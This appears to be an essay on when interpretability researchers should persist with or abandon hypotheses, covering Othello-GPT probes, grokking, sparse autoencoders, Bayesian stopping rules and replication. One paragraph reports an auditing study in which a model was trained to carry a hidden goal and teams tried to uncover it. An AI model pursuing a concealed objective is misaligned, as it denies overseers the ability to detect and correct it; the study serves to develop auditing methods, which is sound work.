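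The change rescued the hypothesis from a failed test, but it was not ad hoc. If the model uses these directions, adding the "mine" direction for a square should change which moves the model considers legal. When Nanda and colleagues tried this on 1,000 positions, the model's predictions for the altered board averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. Li and colleagues' more complicated method of editing the activations averaged 0.12. Nanda and colleagues also erased discs, which Li and colleagues had not tried, and the average was 0.02. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which also fits the new labels.

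Other researchers have found similar results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports 99.5% accuracy with the same labels. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* reports training seven language models on the game and concludes that all of them learn the layout of the board. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes how the result led one sceptic to reconsider. The sceptic had objected that a powerful enough non-linear probe could work out the board from the list of moves by itself, which a linear probe isn't powerful enough to do.

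The account doesn't explain why, in the second half of a game, the model often computes the legal moves before the layer where the full board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may use simpler circuits when few squares are empty.

### Whether the linear hypothesis still rules anything out

Othello-GPT also shows how the linear hypothesis could become impossible to refute. Whenever a linear probe fails, a supporter can say that nobody has found the right feature yet. Nanda and colleagues recognise this problem and imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. Someone could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. If researchers may redefine the feature after every failure, no failed probe can count against the hypothesis.

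Some features don't fit the original hypothesis no matter how researchers label them. A language model that places the months on a circle can't represent them along one direction, because December has to be next to January. The helix that some models use for numbers doesn't fit either. So supporters of the hypothesis now allow a feature to occupy several dimensions.

This change has led to a successful prediction. If the helix is the right description, it should replace a number's activations successfully, and it largely did when Kantamneni and Tegmark tested it. But the number of dimensions has to be small and stated in advance, because a feature allowed to use all 4,096 dimensions of a layer in Llama 3 8B would fit any data.

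The revised hypothesis also needs a definition of "linear" that some network could violate. Under the definition Olah proposed in 2024, adding the representations of two features represents both together, and a longer vector in the same direction represents a stronger version of the same feature. A network that used short and long vectors in one direction to represent different things would violate this definition.

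Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) describe networks like that in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained small recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind today's language models, to repeat a sequence of tokens. Some of the networks distinguished the tokens' positions by the size of the vectors instead of their direction. So the revised hypothesis does rule something out, and it is false as a claim about all neural networks. It could still be true of most features in large language models, but a supporter who says this should also say how many exceptions would be too many.

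### Grokking and circuit efficiency

Grokking is a delayed improvement in small networks. A network trained on some of the sums in modular addition soon gets all of those right but fails on the rest. If training continues long enough, it suddenly starts to get the rest right too. Its training score has been nearly perfect for a long time by then, so it isn't obvious why anything should change.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that two circuits compete. One memorises the training examples, and the other applies a general method but takes longer to learn. The training minimises

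prediction error + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights).

The second term, called weight decay, penalises large weights. A circuit is more efficient if it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. Once the network has learned both circuits, training can lower the total by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

A memorising circuit needs larger weights for every extra example, while a general one doesn't. Suppose memorising takes one unit of squared weight per 100 examples and the general circuit always takes 15. The general circuit then becomes more efficient above 1,500 examples.

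Varma and colleagues used this crossover to predict an effect that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. If a network that has learned the general method continues training on a small enough part of the data, it should go back to memorising, which they called ungrokking. They predicted that test accuracy would drop sharply near the critical amount of data, and that the strength of weight decay would not affect the final accuracy, because it penalises both circuits in the same way. Both predictions were correct. They were risky because ordinary forgetting gives no reason to expect a sharp threshold that is the same for every strength of weight decay.

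Varma and colleagues also predicted semi-grokking, a late improvement to a middling score when the two circuits are about equally efficient. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums, and at least six clearly showed it. This result supports their theory less strongly because, as they say, the theory did not strictly imply semi-grokking. Training might instead have settled entirely on one circuit, so they would have kept the theory even if they had found no semi-grokking.

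The theory's main weakness is that grokking can happen without weight decay, as other researchers had already observed. Varma and colleagues admitted that their explanation was incomplete and suggested that some other effect of training also favours efficient circuits. This would explain why grokking is slower when weight decay is weaker, but researchers already knew about the slowdown. Until somebody identifies the other effect and uses it to predict something new, the suggestion only protects the theory from a known counterexample.

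More exceptions have appeared since then. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes experiments by Kumar and colleagues and by Golechha in which the overall size of the weights rose as the network began to generalise. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors and stops the network from lowering its loss just by scaling up its outputs.

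Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, trained a network to imitate another that had already grokked addition with a different modulus. The new network generalised with only 20% of the possible sums, without weight decay, and while its weights grew. They conclude that weight decay and shrinking weights can't be the primary explanations of grokking. That goes too far, because the new network learned from a teacher that already had the general method. Without a teacher, their networks grokked within 15,000 steps only with weight decay.

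Some recent evidence suggests otherwise. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that five networks of the same width grokked when their weights had shrunk to a similar size, with a spread of about 15% around the average. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) calls the growing agreement on such a threshold purely observational, and cites work in which rewarding sparse weights instead of small ones also produced grokking.

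Circuit efficiency, as an explanation of grokking, is a good example of productive persistence up to 2023 because it made precise predictions that could easily have failed. It is probably still part of the explanation when weight decay is present. It has done worse as a complete theory, and evidence since 2023 has mostly narrowed its scope.

### Sparse autoencoders

Research on sparse autoencoders is harder to judge. Its central idea is that a network builds each activation vector from a few meaningful directions, and that an autoencoder can recover those directions.

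Researchers have repaired the method several times. Early versions penalised the total strength of the active features, which made every feature too weak. Later designs fixed this, for example by keeping a set number of the strongest features and dropping the penalty. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) described another fault, in which a feature for words that begin with S might fail to respond to "short" because a separate feature for that word responds instead. Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest small sets of features inside larger ones, reduced the problem.

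These repairs mostly worked as intended, but improving the score a design was built to improve is only a mundane success. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider usefulness on a further task an especially important kind of novel success, and they list several that researchers have tested the features on, including removing knowledge from a model and building more robust classifiers.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of this kind in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Probes on sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes on the activations, and training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but did not claim they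 were useless.

Defenders replied that this was the wrong test. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that autoencoders should be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, since a researcher who already knows the concept can collect labelled examples and train a probe.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, some with the help of sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed. Because the successful teams also had the training data, the result doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

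The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the original claim. Researchers had hoped that the features were the network's own units of computation. A tool can be useful for suggesting hypotheses even if its features are not those units, so evidence that it is useful does little to support the original claim.

Other evidence has also made the stronger claim harder to defend. Autoencoders with partly random components came close to fully trained ones on several measures, and most features did not reappear when researchers changed the training seed. Autoencoders also leave unexplained error in their reconstructions. None of this refutes the central idea, because the true directions might exist even if current autoencoders fail to find them. But nothing could refute that claim unless somebody says which method should find the directions, and on which network.

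The weaker claim, that sparse autoencoders are especially good for discovery, would be easy to test. Researchers could plant several unusual behaviours in a model and give two groups the same amount of time to find them. One group would use sparse autoencoders and the other simpler methods, such as asking a language model to compare outputs. If the first group repeatedly found no more than the second, the claim's supporters would have to give it up. As of 2026, the programme has produced some real discoveries, but many of its repairs have improved only its scores on its own metrics.

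### How quickly confidence should fall

A search that finds nothing should lower a researcher's confidence, even if it can't prove that there is nothing to find. Suppose a researcher starts out 60% confident that a regularity has an explanation that current methods could find. If it does, each week of work has a 25% chance of finding it. By Bayes' rule, the researcher's confidence after n empty weeks should be

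0.6 × 0.75ⁿ / (0.6 × 0.75ⁿ + 0.4).

| Weeks without success | Confidence that a findable explanation exists | Chance of finding it in the next week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 15% |
| 2 | 46% | 11% |
| 4 | 32% | 8% |
| 8 | 13% | 3% |
| 12 | 5% | 1% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but whatever the numbers, if each week had some chance of success, a week without success is evidence against a findable explanation. A researcher who is still 60% confident after eight such weeks is behaving as if the work could never have succeeded, which is why confidence that stays the same after every failure is a warning sign.

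The researcher might answer that the problem was harder than expected. If the weekly chance of finding an explanation, assuming one exists, was 5%, confidence that one exists should still be about 50% after eight weeks without success. But the chance of finding it in the next week is then only 2.5%. Assuming the problem is harder makes it easier to keep believing that an explanation exists, but it also weakens the case for looking.

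A new method can justify raising the estimate again. The 40% chance that current methods would find nothing covers two possibilities. Say there was a 15% chance that the explanation exists but only a new kind of tool could find it, and a 25% chance that no short explanation exists. Eight empty weeks with the old methods tell us nothing about which of these is true. If somebody then invents a tool that could find either kind of explanation, the probability that one is within reach rises from 13% to

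(0.06 + 0.15) / (0.06 + 0.15 + 0.25) ≈ 46%,

where 0.06 is 0.6 × 0.75⁸. The tool has to have earned this, preferably by finding the right answer in networks whose mechanisms are already known. Renaming the old method or running it on a larger computer would justify a much smaller increase.

Persistence also raises the risk of accepting a wrong explanation. If a researcher tests a new candidate each week at the usual threshold of 0.05, and all of them are wrong, the chance that at least one passes within 12 weeks is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Setting aside some data at the start, and using it only once to test the final candidate, reduces the risk to 5%.

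### What to settle before starting

A stopping rule is a condition, set before the search begins, for ending it. The researcher can derive one from the figures in the table. Suppose the explanation would be worth 15 weeks of work. Another week is then worthwhile as long as its chance of success is more than 1 in 15, or about 6.7%. That chance is 8% after four weeks without success and about 6.6% after five, so the search should end after the fifth week.

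The exact week for stopping matters less than choosing it early, because a researcher who has spent five weeks has reasons to want a sixth. The stopping rule could also depend on results. For example, a researcher could agree to stop if a linear probe does no better on the trained network than on 20 randomised ones.

Registering a prediction means recording it, with a date, before running the experiment. The record should include which result would count against the explanation, and each later amendment to the explanation should have its own entry with its new predictions. A reader could then count how many amendments led to a confirmed prediction and how many only made the explanation fit a failed one.

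Some evidence from psychology suggests that such commitments matter. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary papers with registered reports, which journals accept based on the study plan, before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, which could explain part of the gap, but it is hard to believe that psychologists' hypotheses are right 96% of the time.

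Publishing negative results saves others from repeating the same search and makes estimates of the chance of success more realistic. A useful report gives the methods, the time spent, and the smallest effect the experiment could have detected. Google DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders is valuable partly because it includes the attempted repair with chat data, which other teams would otherwise have had to try.

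The report should also list conditions for reopening the search, such as a new method that has worked on known cases, the same regularity appearing in unrelated models, or evidence that the regularity is more harmful than it seemed. Renewed optimism should not be a condition, because it could arise at any time.

Finally, someone else should rerun the work. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that checks interpretability research by running its code and testing whether the findings extend to new models or data. Of the 30 pieces of research they tried it on, more than 90% had a reproducibility problem and 80% had a coherence problem, such as a conclusion that the results didn't support. The agent found 67 of the 87 failures that human experts identified, and another 51 that they had missed.

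The 90% figure does not mean that nine in ten published findings are false. AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 pieces, and one failed check was enough for a piece to count as a failure. Many of the failures were missing software packages or similar faults. The human experts were three of the paper's own authors, and each piece was judged by only one of them.

Some of the failures were more serious. In one case, a rerun gave a correlation of 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66, and Bai and colleagues traced the difference to the use of only some of the examples. The new figure was better for the explanation, but the discrepancy still casts doubt on the original evaluation. The agent also compares the research plan with the code, which can reveal that somebody replaced the planned method with one that gave a more favourable result. A reader of the finished paper would be unlikely to notice this.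 The human experts took an average of 2.2 hours per piece, which adds little to a search that has lasted for weeks.
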